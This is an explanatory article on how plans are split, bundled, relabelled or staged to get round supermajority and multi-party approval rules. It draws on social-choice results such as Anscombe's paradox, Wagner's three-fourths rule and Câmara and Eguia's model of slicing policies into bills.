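# Splitting decisions to avoid supermajority or multi-party approval

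## Approval thresholds and what counts as one decision

Splitting a decision means dividing one plan into parts and putting each to a separate vote, so that at least some parts face an easier approval rule than the whole plan would. A town council that needs a two-thirds vote for any large contract may sign two small contracts instead. A negotiator who needs every member state's consent for a treaty may move the trade chapters, which need fewer consents, into a separate text, as the European Commission did with the EU-Mercosur agreement. Splitting can occur wherever a body has a harder approval rule for important decisions than for others, including in parliaments, on company boards, in public purchasing, and possibly in the approval of large AI training runs, if governments come to require it.

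Splitting a decision sometimes defeats the purpose of a stricter approval rule, but it can also be a sensible way to get work done. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the rule is for and what the body treats as a single decision.

### The rules themselves

An approval threshold is the share of votes, or the set of parties, whose consent a decision needs. The most familiar is a simple majority, which is anything over half. A supermajority is a higher threshold, usually two-thirds or three-quarters. Under unanimity, every member has a veto. If a proposal falls short, the status quo continues, so higher thresholds protect it more.

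A threshold of "over half" is incomplete unless the rule also specifies half of what. *Absolute Voting Rules* (Vermeule, 2005) considers a body of 100 members in which at least 51 must take part for a vote to have effect. If the base is only the members who vote, a simple majority can be as few as 26 members and a two-thirds majority as few as 34. If the base is all members, the figures are 51 and 67. Changing the base can therefore increase the number of votes needed by more than changing the fraction does. When the base is all members, absences leave fewer people to vote yes but don't reduce the number of yes votes needed, so an abstention has the effect of a vote against.

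Some rules set two conditions at once. In the Council of the European Union, where ministers of the 27 member states vote, most legislation needs a double majority. The Council's *How does the Council vote?* explains that at least 55% of the states (15 of 27) must be in favour, and those states must hold at least 65% of the Union's population. Procedural questions need 14 states, only one fewer, so nearly all the extra difficulty of passing legislation comes from the population condition, which stops a group of small countries from passing a law by themselves. The Council needs unanimity on a few sensitive subjects, including foreign policy, enlargement and the harmonisation of indirect taxes, though a state that abstains does not block the decision.

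Multi-party approval requires consent from each of several specified bodies, states or groups. Under an ordinary count, a proposer who loses one supporter can find another, but here extra support from one party does not make up for another's refusal. *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough survey by the research group Forethought, includes two examples. The United Nations Security Council needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. The council of the International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, has four chambers: large consumers of the minerals, large investors in the mining, exporters, and developing states. A substantive decision there needs two-thirds of all members and at least a tie in every chamber.

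To see how splitting works, suppose a council has nine members. A project that costs 100 or more needs six votes (two-thirds), and a cheaper project needs five (a bare majority). Both thresholds are out of all nine members, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. A project with six supporters passes at any price and one with four fails at any price, so the higher threshold changes the result only when exactly five members are in favour.

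### Why ask for more votes at all

The standard answer comes from *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. Econlib has its sixth chapter online, titled *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. They imagine a person who must choose a voting rule before knowing which side of later votes he will be on, and who expects two kinds of cost.

Buchanan and Tullock use "external cost" to mean the cost that other people's decisions will impose on an individual. They start with the extreme case of a town where any single resident can order road repairs, paid for by a property tax on everyone. Each resident compares the full benefit of a smooth street outside his own house with his small share of the bill, so the town spends far too much on roads. If two residents must agree, fewer such orders go through, and fewer still if three must agree. If everyone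 must agree, the expected external cost is zero, because nobody consents to a decision that leaves him worse off.

The other is the difficulty of reaching agreement, which instead rises with the threshold. At low thresholds, a member who demands too much for his vote is easy to replace. Close to unanimity, nearly every consent is indispensable, so each member can hold out for most of the gain, and in a sizable group many worthwhile bargains never happen. In the council of nine, a proposer with four allies can seek a fifth vote from any of the other five members, whereas under unanimity the last member could set his own terms because no one could replace him.

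If k is the number of people who must agree, C(k) is the expected external cost and D(k) is the expected decision cost, then C falls and D rises as k increases. The best rule for that person is the k that minimizes C(k) + D(k). Buchanan and Tullock point out that a simple majority has no special status here unless one of the two curves has a sharp kink at the midpoint, and they see no reason to expect one.

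The curves, and therefore the best k, differ from one kind of decision to another. Where a vote can take away someone's property rights, the external cost stays high until nearly everyone has to agree, and a person will accept a great deal of bargaining in return for protection. Their example is a zoning board that wants to change the permitted use of one plot, which may need near-consensus among the neighbouring owners. For ordinary public services, being on the losing side does less harm, so a lower threshold is enough. A group that reasons like this ends up with different rules for different decisions. Forethought's survey finds roughly this pattern among international organisations, which usually apply their strictest rules to money, security and amendments to the founding text. The International Monetary Fund, which gives larger economies more votes, requires 70% of the votes for investment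 decisions and 85% to change members' quotas.

In *Political Design Meets Policy Complexity*, Pongou and Tondji (2020) use a model to test Rousseau's maxim that the graver the question, the nearer the vote should come to unanimity. In the model, a designer who doesn't know members' preferences looks for the smallest majority that will produce stable and efficient outcomes, where efficient means that nobody could be made better off without hurting someone else. If members vote once, on a challenger against the status quo, the result roughly supports Rousseau, because the required majority grows with the number of competing alternatives. If sponsors can amend or withdraw a proposal before the final vote, and members have firm preferences, a simple majority is best however many alternatives there are. This second result is a real challenge to the practice of reserving supermajorities for weighty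 matters. But the model doesn't consider how badly a vote can hurt the people who lose it, which is Buchanan and Tullock's starting point.

In their own argument, they assign a rule to each class of decision but take the classes as given. That gap matters more here, because a proposer who can choose which class a plan falls into can also choose how much protection its opponents get.

### What brings the harder rule into play

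A body with more than one approval threshold needs a way to tell which one applies. A trigger is the feature of a decision that makes the higher threshold apply, and most triggers concern the decision's size or subject.

Article 159 of the Swiss constitution (1999) sets a higher approval threshold for some decisions because of their subject and for others because of their size. Each chamber of parliament normally decides by a majority of those who vote, but declaring a federal act urgent requires a majority of all members in each chamber. The same higher threshold applies to subsidies, guarantee credits and spending ceilings that involve new one-off spending of more than 20 million francs or new recurring spending of more than 2 million. The Swiss Federal Finance Administration calls this spending rule the spending brake and says it is meant to help keep the federal budget in balance.

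A subsidy of 3 million francs a year costs 30 million over ten years, but no single year's payment comes near the 20 million limit for one-off spending. If that were the only limit, a proposer could argue that each payment was a small decision. The lower limit for recurring spending prevents this by counting all the payments as one decision.

A proposer can avoid a size trigger by cutting a plan almost anywhere, as long as every piece falls below the limit. This doesn't work with a subject trigger, since half of a constitutional amendment is still a constitutional amendment. The proposer has to find a part of the plan that lacks the triggering feature altogether and separate it from the rest. A few triggers depend instead on who makes the proposal. In the EU, the share of states needed for a qualified majority rises from 55% to 72% when the proposal does not come from the Commission or the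 Union's High Representative for foreign affairs, according to the Council of the European Union.

All of these rules depend on a shared understanding of where one decision ends and the next begins. The unit of decision is whatever the body puts to one vote or approval and counts as a single decision. In the council of nine, two playgrounds in different districts at 80 each are plainly two units, but two halves of one bridge at 80 each are harder to see as separate units. Some bodies add an aggregation rule, which counts several units together to determine which threshold applies.

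### Splitting and the things that resemble it

Splitting divides one plan into several decisions, some or all of which have easier approval requirements. Four other manoeuvres can have similar results.

Bundling, the opposite of splitting, joins separate matters into one decision so that they pass or fail together. *Slicing and Bundling* (Câmara and Eguia, 2017), whose "slicing" is close to what splitting means here, describes the omnibus bill as the standard tool for getting unpopular policies through a legislature by combining them with popular ones. Bundling can also defeat popular proposals. The preprint *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* studies an agenda setter (whoever chooses what comes to a vote and in what parts) who prefers the unpopular side of every issue and packs popular proposals into bundles that fail. A size trigger lets an agenda setter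 also use bundling to raise the number of votes required. In the council of nine, two projects that cost 80 each and have five supporters each will both pass separately. Joined, they cost 160 and need a sixth vote.

Relabelling keeps the plan to a single vote but changes its description until the trigger for extra approval no longer seems to apply. For example, the council's treasurer might record a purchase of 110 as 95 by subtracting the expected resale value of the old equipment. Much then depends on who makes the final decision about how a plan is described. Under the permanent agreements of Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, substantive matters on the board of governors needed far more votes than procedural ones. The chairman ruled on whether a matter was substantive or procedural, and Forethought notes that overturning his ruling took a two-thirds majority.

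A proposer can also keep the project whole and change the rule first. The five supporters of a project at 160 might move to raise the limit from 100 to 200, then pass the project with their five votes. Whether this works depends on how many votes it takes to raise the limit.

Staging a plan in order to learn is the hardest case to tell from splitting. The council approves a trial at 80, waits a year, looks at the results and then votes on another 80. On paper this can look identical to a split project. But in a staged plan the second vote is open, because the results might change members' minds and they can stop after the first stage and still have something useful. If the proposer has already settled on both stages, or if stopping would leave the town with a half-built bridge it can't use, the second vote decides very little.

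### Two ways a proposer can gain

The simpler way to avoid a supermajority is to keep each decision below the size that triggers it. Suppose five members of a council want a project that costs 160, and four oppose it. As a single project it needs six votes and fails. The proposer then splits it into two contracts at 80, each of which needs only five votes, and the same five members pass both. The council spends the same money on the same project, but the four opponents can no longer block it. If the six-vote rule exists because large sums can do large harm to those who lose the vote, splitting the project defeats the rule's purpose, since the two contracts together do them as much harm as the single project would have.

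The other way needs no trigger. Here each part wins under the same threshold at which the whole would lose. Let a plan have two parts, A and B, at 40 each, so that even together they stay under 100 and five votes are enough throughout. The members value the parts like this, with the status quo at zero:

| Members | Part A | Part B | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Four | +1 | −2 | −1 |
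| Another four | −2 | +1 | −1 |

Part A passes with five votes, from the first member and the first group of four. Part B also passes with five, from the first member and the other four. If the proposer had put both parts to a single vote, eight of the nine members would have voted no, and those eight are now worse off than if the council had done nothing. Câmara and Eguia build on the same possibility, with a proposer who chooses how to divide a whole platform of policies.

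The two ways of splitting a decision need different remedies. An aggregation rule works for the split contracts, because 80 and 80 make 160 and the six-vote rule applies again. It doesn't help with parts A and B, which total only 80 and so stay under the five-vote rule. To protect those eight members, the council would have to decide both parts in a single vote.

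## When every part passes and the whole would fail

Even without a scheming proposer, a committee that votes item by item can pass a plan in pieces that it would reject as a whole, as with parts A and B. This can happen when every member votes honestly. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a version of the problem, now known as Anscombe's paradox, in a 1976 essay on how fulfilling the majority's will can frustrate the majority.

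Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, illustrate it with five voters and three issues:

| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | All three as a package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | no | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
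| Result | passes 3–2 | passes 3–2 | passes 3–2 | fails 2–3 |

Every voter gives the three issues equal weight, so a voter backs the package if he favours at least two of them. Voters 1, 2 and 3 each favour only one, so they would rather see all three defeated.

This looks less strange given that the majority is a different group of people on each issue, as Miller (2015) points out in *Complexities of Majority Voting*. Voters 4 and 5 belong to all three majorities, but the third vote they need comes from a different person each time.

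Ostrogorski's paradox, named after a Russian critic of political parties, is closely related. Suppose one party supports all three proposals and another opposes them all, and each voter picks the party they agree with on more proposals. The second party wins 3–2, although each proposal has majority support.

Mbih and Valeu (2016), in *La vulnérabilité de la règle de la majorité*, show that Anscombe's and Ostrogorski's paradoxes do not always occur together. They define Anscombe's paradox as a case where more than half the voters are on the losing side of more than half the votes. Ostrogorski's is a case where most motions pass but most voters would reject the platform containing all of them, or the reverse. In one of their examples, only Anscombe's paradox occurs. Two motions pass and one fails, and three of the five voters disagree with two outcomes each, but four of the five would have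 accepted the whole platform. When the number of motions is odd and all of them pass, either both paradoxes occur or neither does.

### How large the majorities must be

Each issue in the five-voter example passes with only 60% of the votes. As majorities grow, fewer votes are on the losing side, and eventually there are too few for most voters to lose on most issues. Wagner (1983), in *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths*, put the average majority at which this becomes impossible at three-quarters.

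The proof works by counting opinions. Let N be the number of voters, K the number of issues and m the average share of voters on the winning side. There are NK opinions, one per voter per issue, and (1 − m)NK of them are on the losing side. Let f be the share of voters who disagree with more than half of the outcomes. Each of these voters holds more than K/2 losing opinions, so together they hold more than fNK/2. This can't exceed the total number of losing opinions, so f < 2(1 − m). If m is at least 3/4, f is less than 1/2, and these voters cannot be a majority. Only the average matters, so an issue that passes with 95% can make up for one that passes with 55%.

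Wagner's sequel, *Avoiding Anscombe's paradox* (1984), generalises the rule. If the average majority is at least 1 − αβ, then no more than a share β of the voters can disagree with more than a share α of the outcomes. Setting both α and β to 1/2 gives the three-quarters rule. If a body wants no more than a third of its voters to lose on most issues, then α is 1/2, β is 1/3, and the average majority has to be at least 1 − 1/6, or 5/6.

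A two-thirds rule on each part falls short of both figures. In the council of nine, suppose that four members like all five parts of a plan. The other five members like two parts each, with each part liked by two of them. Every part then passes with six votes, exactly two-thirds. But those five members each dislike three of the five parts, so the whole plan would lose 5–4. This can't happen at two-thirds with only three parts, because a member who opposes the whole must dislike at least two of them, and there aren't enough "no" votes for a majority of members to do so.

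Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023), in *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*, suggest that Wagner's rule is one reason why some constitutional amendments need three-quarters of the vote. The rule can only be a justification after the fact, since such thresholds are much older. They also cite a result that the paradox cannot occur, however narrow the majorities, if every two voters differ on fewer than about 41% of the issues. The five-voter example does not meet this condition, because voters 1 and 2 differ on two of the three issues.

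When the paradox occurs, changing a few results may end it. *The Price of Majority Support* (Fritsch and Wattenhofer, 2022) gives an example with nine voters and seven topics. Each of the seven results has majority support, but five voters would rather have all seven reversed than keep them all. Reversing just one result wins over one of those five, which is enough for a majority. The paper also proves that there is always a combination of results that at least half the voters support and that follows the majority on slightly more than half the topics, and that in some cases no combination can do better.

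### When one part matters more than the rest

Equal weights make the counting easy, but they are often unrealistic. A member may mildly like two parts of a plan and detest the third. Losing that one vote can be enough to turn him against the whole plan, so we can learn little about his view of the whole from the number of votes he won.

A weaker guarantee survives. Suppose a plan has k parts and a share q of the voters backs each one. The share who oppose any given part is 1 − q. In the worst case these groups of opponents don't overlap at all, so at most k(1 − q) of the voters oppose something in the plan. Everyone else backs every part and therefore backs the whole, which gives the whole the support of at least

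1 − k(1 − q).

When the formula gives a negative number, the guarantee is simply zero. It shrinks quickly as the number of parts grows:

| Share backing each part | 2 parts | 3 parts | 4 parts | 5 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3/4 | 50% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 9/10 | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% |

Parts A and B each passed with five votes out of nine, so the formula gives a bound of 1 − 2 × 4/9, or one member in nine. The example meets this bound exactly, because only one member wanted both parts.

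Three voters are enough to reach zero. Each of them likes two parts of a plan and strongly dislikes the other:

| Voter | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | +1 | −3 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | −3 | −1 |

Every part passes 2–1, but the whole plan would lose 3–0. If each −3 were −1 instead, the votes on the parts would be the same, but each voter would gain 1 overall and the plan would pass unanimously. So the votes on the separate parts can't show whether everyone wants the whole plan or nobody does.

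Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker give a similar warning about their own results. They study elections in which hardly anyone voted for the winning combination of candidates or measures, and they stress that voters would not necessarily reject such a combination. In 1993 majorities in the US House of Representatives approved both the budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, though only 18% of members voted for both. Two majorities can therefore overlap very little in practice, but the House might still have approved the two measures together, because a member who voted for only one of them may have preferred both to neither.

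The bound describes the worst case, in which the groups opposing each part overlap as little as possible. If opinions on the parts are unrelated, the share of voters who back every part is q^k. With four parts at 75% support each, about 32% of voters would then back all four, whereas the bound guarantees none. If the same people support every part, as tends to happen when parties vote as blocs, that share can be as high as q.

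The rule of three-fourths no longer works by counting votes alone once voters weight the parts differently. If ten voters consider ten parts, and each detests a different part so much that it outweighs the other nine, every part passes 9–1. The average majority is 90%, yet all ten voters would reject the whole. Baharav and colleagues fix the rule by having each voter divide one unit of weight among the parts according to importance. If at least three-quarters of the total weight is on the winning side, opponents of the package can't outnumber its supporters. In the example, less than half the weight is on the winning side. A body that records only yes and no votes can't apply this rule because it doesn't know the weights.

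The guarantees are stronger when all voters agree on how much weight each issue carries, even if some issues carry more than others. Baharav and colleagues show that if every issue then has three-quarters support, no other combination of results could beat the package in a direct vote. There is also always some combination that at least as many voters support as oppose and that follows the issue-by-issue majorities on issues carrying more than half the total weight. This second guarantee no longer holds if voters have even two different sets of weights, and the acceptable combinations can then be almost entirely unlike the issue-by-issue result. They also prove that, even with equal weights, checking whether some other combination would win is computationally intractable in general when there are many issues.

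### What each part would need

The bound can also be turned around. To guarantee that a share s of the voters backs a whole made of k parts, each part needs the support of

q = 1 − (1 − s)/k.

To guarantee that the same two-thirds of voters support every part, each part needs 5/6 of the vote if there are two parts, 8/9 if there are three and 11/12 if there are four. In the council of nine, that means eight votes for each part when there are two or three parts, and all nine when there are four.

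This is the counting argument behind Wagner's rule, with a different definition of a frustrated voter. Under equal weights, a voter opposes the whole only if he loses on more than half the parts, so an average of 5/6 is enough however many parts there are. With unequal weights, losing on one part may be enough to make him oppose the whole, so the requirement rises with each additional part. A body that tried to protect its two-thirds rule by raising the threshold on each part would soon give every member something close to a veto. A single vote on the whole would require less agreement and would test directly whether two-thirds want it.

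### Voters who judge the parts together

These results on separate votes all assume that preferences are separable, meaning that a voter's opinion of one part doesn't depend on what happens to the others. This assumption can easily fail. Suppose all nine council members would like a swimming pool or an ice rink but think the town can't afford both. If they vote on both at once, on separate ballots, and each member judges each project alone, both pass 9–0 and all nine regret the result. Applied to these votes, the formula would wrongly guarantee unanimous support for building both.

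Splitting a proposal can also make every part fail when the whole would pass. A bridge and its access road are useless without each other, so members who would gladly pay for both may vote against each one if they can't be sure of getting the other.

Sometimes logic connects the parts to the whole. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, describes a court of three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Liability requires both that there was a valid contract and that the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. Each point therefore passes 2–1, but only one judge thinks the defendant is liable. The bound still holds, because a judge who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion, and this case meets it exactly.

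### Parts taken in sequence, and voting cycles

Voting in sequence removes some of the difficulty. If the council approves the pool first and then considers the rink, members can compare having both with having only the pool, and they will vote against the rink. For sequential votes, the bound holds without separable preferences, provided that each voter ranks the possible outcomes consistently and, at every step, compares the proposal with what is then in force, without looking ahead. A voter who then votes yes at every step prefers each position to the one before it, and must therefore prefer the end to the beginning.

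If the whole would nevertheless lose to the original status quo, the votes form a cycle. The classic example, from the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, has three voters and three options. One voter ranks them X, Y, Z, the next ranks them Y, Z, X, and the last ranks them Z, X, Y. If Z is in force, the voters will replace it with Y by 2–1, then replace Y with X by 2–1. A direct vote to replace Z with X would have failed 1–2, and the same voters would now go back from X to Z by 2–1.

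The bound also gives the threshold above which such cycles are impossible. Nobody with a consistent ranking can approve of every step in a cycle. If a cycle has k steps, each with support q, the bound says that at least 1 − k(1 − q) of voters approve of them all. That share must be zero, so q can't be more than 1 − 1/k. A threshold above two-thirds therefore rules out cycles of three steps, and one above three-quarters rules out cycles of four. Ruling out longer cycles takes a higher threshold, and only unanimity rules out cycles of every length.

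A threshold of exactly two-thirds doesn't prevent a cycle, even one of only three steps. If the council of nine is split into three blocs of three with Condorcet's rankings, each step gets six votes. The council could adopt a plan in two parts, each by a two-thirds majority, and then undo the whole plan by another two-thirds majority.

### How likely it is

Mbih and Valeu calculate how often the paradoxes occur with three equally weighted motions decided by simple majority. A voter can answer three motions in eight patterns of yes and no, and their main model treats every way of distributing the voters among those patterns as equally likely. In a large electorate, Anscombe's paradox then occurs in 3.1% of cases, Ostrogorski's in 17.2%, and both in 0.8%.

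If all three parts of a plan have passed, the chance that most voters oppose the whole package is about 3% in the model. By symmetry, all three motions pass in one case out of eight, and a majority would reject the whole in one out of 32 of those cases. The 17% figure doesn't apply here because most of it comes from platforms where some motions pass and others fail.

More parts make Anscombe's paradox rarer under these assumptions. In simulations with 99 voters, Mbih and Valeu find it in 1.8% of cases with five motions, 0.8% with seven and 0.16% with eleven. With four motions the rate is only about 0.001%, because a voter who wins two and loses two doesn't count as frustrated.

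These are reasons not to suspect every agenda of containing a package that would fail as a whole, but they depend heavily on equal weights. The estimates leave out strong dislikes like those in the three-voter table, which can turn a voter against the whole after a single loss. Real voters' preferences also aren't randomly distributed. Bloc voting makes the paradox less likely because the same people win each time, while a list of local projects, each popular in a different set of districts, may come much closer to the pattern that produces it. The calculations also take the list of motions as given, but a proposer who knows how members will vote can choose parts that will each pass.

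## How a proposer gains by slicing and recombining a plan

A proposer who can put only whole policies to a vote, alone or in bundles, depends on how popular those policies are. Câmara and Eguia study a proposer who can also cut each policy into fractions and combine the fractions into new bills. This proposer can sometimes pass an entire plan that every voter opposes, even though each of its policies would lose on its own.

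The model has one proposer, n voters and a platform of several policies. A bill combines fractions of these policies, such as half of one and all of another. The proposer can write any number of bills, as long as together they don't use more than the whole of any policy. A bill passes if at least q of the n voters approve it, and the contents of every bill that passes take effect. The status quo is worth zero to everyone, and a fraction of a policy is worth the same fraction of its full value, so half of a policy worth +3 is worth +1.5.

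In their main example, a proposer wants to pass policies on education, gun control and taxes, and needs two of three votes:

| Voter | Education | Gun control | Taxes | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | −2 | +3 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | +3 | −1 |

Each policy fails 1–2 on its own, and all three together fail 0–3. If the proposer bundles education with gun control, voters 1 and 2 approve, but the tax policy then has nothing left to join and fails. To pass everything, she cuts each policy in half and writes three bills:

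| Bill | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of education, half of gun control | +0.5 | +0.5 | −2 | passes 2–1 |
| Half of education, half of taxes | +0.5 | −2 | +0.5 | passes 2–1 |
| Half of gun control, half of taxes | −2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | passes 2–1 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 | |

The whole platform is now in force, and all three voters are worse off than under the status quo because each gains a little from two bills and loses more from the third.

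A two-thirds rule doesn't prevent this. If the council of nine has three blocs of three members with these preferences, each bill gets six votes and all nine members lose. A seven-vote rule would prevent it, because every bill would then need votes from all three blocs. Each policy gives 3 to each member of one bloc and takes 2 from each member of the other two, so no mixture of the policies can benefit all three blocs.

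Câmara and Eguia prove that the proposer can always do as well as possible with no more bills than there are policies. They borrow this result from Alonso and Câmara's model of someone designing an experiment to persuade a committee. The two problems are mathematically identical, with each bill corresponding to one possible outcome of the experiment.

### How much protection the voting rule gives

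Câmara and Eguia's general result applies when the platform can't pass as a single bill but at least q voters would strictly gain from some bill. Under any rule short of unanimity, at least n − q + 1 voters then end up no better off than under the status quo. If q or more voters gained, the proposer could add more of her platform to the bills and still have enough votes, so she keeps adding until at most q − 1 voters gain.

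In the council of nine, at least five members fail to gain under a simple majority and at least four under the two-thirds rule. Those are exactly the numbers of "no" votes needed to block a proposal under each rule. But some of these members may only break even, so the result doesn't prove that the council would reject the whole package in a single vote.

Voters can protect themselves by requiring unanimity or by allowing only one bill. Câmara and Eguia prove that neither change makes any voter worse off if all voters rank the policies and the status quo in the same order. This is a strong condition, since voters must agree on which policies are good or bad, though they can disagree about the degree.

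Even voters who agree this much can lose. A second example has two voters, and either one's approval is enough. Both value education at +2. Gun control is worth −1 to voter 1 and −3 to voter 2, and the tax policy is worth −6 to voter 1 and −5 to voter 2. The proposer first combines half of education with all of gun control, which voter 1 approves because he breaks even. She then combines the other half of education with a fifth of the tax policy, which voter 2 approves for the same reason. Across both proposals, voter 1 loses 0.2 and voter 2 loses 2.

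With a limit of one bill, the proposer's best option is to win over voter 1 with all of education, all of gun control and a sixth of the tax policy. Voter 1 then breaks even and voter 2 loses about 1.83, only slightly less than before. Requiring unanimity helps both voters much more, because the proposer can then pass education with only two-thirds of gun control. Voter 1 gains 1.33 and voter 2 breaks even.

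When voters don't share a ranking, the one-bill limit can hurt some of them. In the three-voter example, the proposer could write a single bill with all of education, all of gun control and half of the tax policy. Voters 1 and 2 would break even and approve it, but voter 3 would lose 2.5 instead of 1. The limit also forces voters to accept or reject unrelated matters together.

### Why voters who see it coming still vote yes

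The voters in this model know the whole agenda and one another's preferences, but they still judge each bill on its merits. When they reach the third and last bill, they have no later vote to influence. The values of the bills add up, so the third is worth the same to each voter whether or not the earlier ones passed. A vote on the second bill therefore can't affect the vote on the third, and voters judge the second on its merits too. The same reasoning applies to the first.

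When voter 1 considers the first bill in the education example, he expects the other two bills to pass whatever he does. He ends up at −1 if he votes yes and at −1.5 if he votes no, because the first bill then fails. He would prefer all three bills to fail, but he can't stop the one that hurts him, because voters 2 and 3 both support it. All three voters would gain from an agreement to reject every bill, but each would then have a reason to break it.

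Foresight can also fail to protect voters when each proposal replaces the last. In the model of Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, the agenda setter makes a new proposal in each round after seeing the previous result. Only the policy left standing after the final round takes effect. In their example, the agenda setter prefers W to X, X to Y and Y to Z, and Z is the status quo. The three voters have these rankings:

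| Voter | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

All three voters prefer Z to W. With three rounds, the agenda setter nevertheless gets W by proposing Y, then X, then W.

In a direct vote, Y beats Z, X beats Y, and W beats X, so with one round left the agenda setter can move the policy one step closer to W. If the voters approve Y in the first round, she has two rounds left and will reach W. If they reject it, Z stays in place, but she can still move the policy from Z to X in the two remaining rounds. The first vote is therefore a choice between W and X, and voters 1 and 3 prefer W. They can't keep Z by voting no once, because the agenda setter will make another proposal.

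Voters 1 and 3 approve all three steps and end up with a policy they like less than the one they started with. This is why the bound 1 − k(1 − q) holds only if voters in a sequence don't look ahead. A voter who looks ahead may approve a step only because refusing it would lead to a worse outcome.

McKelvey showed in 1976 that an agenda setter can lead short-sighted voters to almost any result by choosing the right sequence of proposals when policy has several dimensions. Shepsle and Weingast found in 1984 that voters with foresight limit her power if she must fix her proposals in advance. In the example, she could then get only X. Ali and colleagues show that she regains her power if she can adapt each proposal to the result of the previous vote.

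With enough rounds, the proposer is sure to get her favourite policy if, for every other policy, there is an alternative that she and a majority both prefer. If she can attach payments or local projects to her proposals, the same result holds under any voting rule that gives no single voter a veto. Requiring eight of nine votes then does not guarantee protection, but under unanimity any member who prefers the status quo can keep it by voting no every time.

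The result depends on having a last round. The agenda setter is much weaker in other models, cited by Ali and colleagues, where negotiations can continue indefinitely. Câmara and Eguia explain that voters in those models can reject an attractive proposal because they expect the agenda setter to revise it later into something they don't want. An agenda setter may therefore gain from inventing a deadline.

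### Reforms passed in stages

When a reform takes several years, a proposer can use the prospect of a later vote to win an earlier one. Dewatripont and Roland (1992), in *Economic Reform and Dynamic Political Constraints*, model a government that wants to cut jobs in an industry and make the remaining staff work harder. They had in mind Eastern Europe's move from central planning to markets. They find that under majority rule, the government can win approval for a plan that harms the majority over time. A group that expects to be in the minority later accepts concessions now, and the government uses that group's votes against another group.

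In a simplified version, three groups of equal size, A, B and C, each receive a subsidy worth 10, and the government needs the votes of two groups to change anything. Everyone expects that if nothing passes this year, the government will propose next year to end C's subsidy and give A and B an extra 1 each, which would pass 2–1. This year, the government instead offers a final settlement that ends B's subsidy, cuts C's by 6 and gives A an extra 2. A votes yes because it gains 2 instead of 1, and C votes yes because it loses 6 instead of 10. B and C both end up worse off than if the government had left the subsidies alone, yet C helps to pass the plan because of a threat that the government never has to carry out.

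The economists who developed these models didn't necessarily see staging as an abuse. Dewatripont and Roland conclude that democratic voting may be less of an obstacle to efficient reform than people assume. *Gradualism versus Big Bang* (Wei 1997) finds that a beneficial reform may succeed in stages even if a majority would block it as a whole, because staging can split the opposition. But if voters would accept the reform either way, doing it all at once often has more support and is more efficient. A reform can benefit a country overall and still take away what a supermajority rule was meant to protect, so efficiency doesn't settle whether the staging was fair.

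Splitting a plan may make it harder to pass if several parties each have a veto over every part. *Sequencing of Economic Reforms in the Presence of Political Constraints* (Martinelli and Tommasi, 1997) models a government that can't bind itself to later steps and organised interest groups that can block reforms. Under these conditions, only far-reaching reforms have any hope of success, even if they are quite costly. A group might refuse to give up its privilege first because it has no assurance that the others will later give up theirs. In a single package, all the groups can give up their privileges at once.

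### When the first half is already paid for

Spending money on a first stage can also change the vote on the second. Suppose the council of nine is considering a bridge in two stages that cost 90 each, and only a finished bridge has any value. Five members think it would be worth 200 to the town, and four think it would be worth 150. The whole bridge costs 180, so the four expect a loss of 30 and vote against it. Projects costing more than 100 need six votes, so the bridge fails with five.

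If the council votes on each stage separately, five votes are enough and the first stage passes 5–4. The four opponents then vote for the second stage, which passes 9–0, because spending another 90 will turn a useless half-bridge into something they value at 150, a gain of 60. They correctly ignore the first 90, since the town can't get it back, so they aren't committing the sunk-cost fallacy of continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it.

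If v is the value of the finished project and c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages, a voter who opposes the whole will support the second stage when

c₂ < v < c₁ + c₂.

For the four opponents, any first stage that costs more than 30 is enough, because finishing the bridge then costs less than 150.

A unanimous second vote therefore doesn't mean that the whole plan had unanimous support, or even enough to pass. If the council noticed only at the second stage that the total cost had reached 180, and then required six votes, the bridge would still pass 9–0. To protect the four opponents, the council has to apply the six-vote rule to the first stage.

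This tactic usually needs something else to get the first stage approved. If all nine members valued the bridge at 150 and knew the full cost, they would see that approving the first stage meant paying for both, and they would reject it. Here the easier rule for small projects lets five members commit the other four. A low estimate of the second stage's cost could also win over members who would otherwise vote no.

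### How far the assumptions hold

Câmara and Eguia assume that the same proposer controls every bill. They think this is reasonable for a session of the US Congress, where senior members of the majority party control the agenda. If control passes from one member to another, the power remains but may go to someone else. In one model they cite, members take turns revising the same policy in a known order, and the last proposer gets most of the benefits.

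Their assumption that policies are divisible is less secure. They give the example of a space programme, which a proposer could divide into missions to Mars, Jupiter and the Moon, or make smaller by sending rovers instead of astronauts. A bridge can't be divided this way, because half of one isn't worth half as much as the whole.

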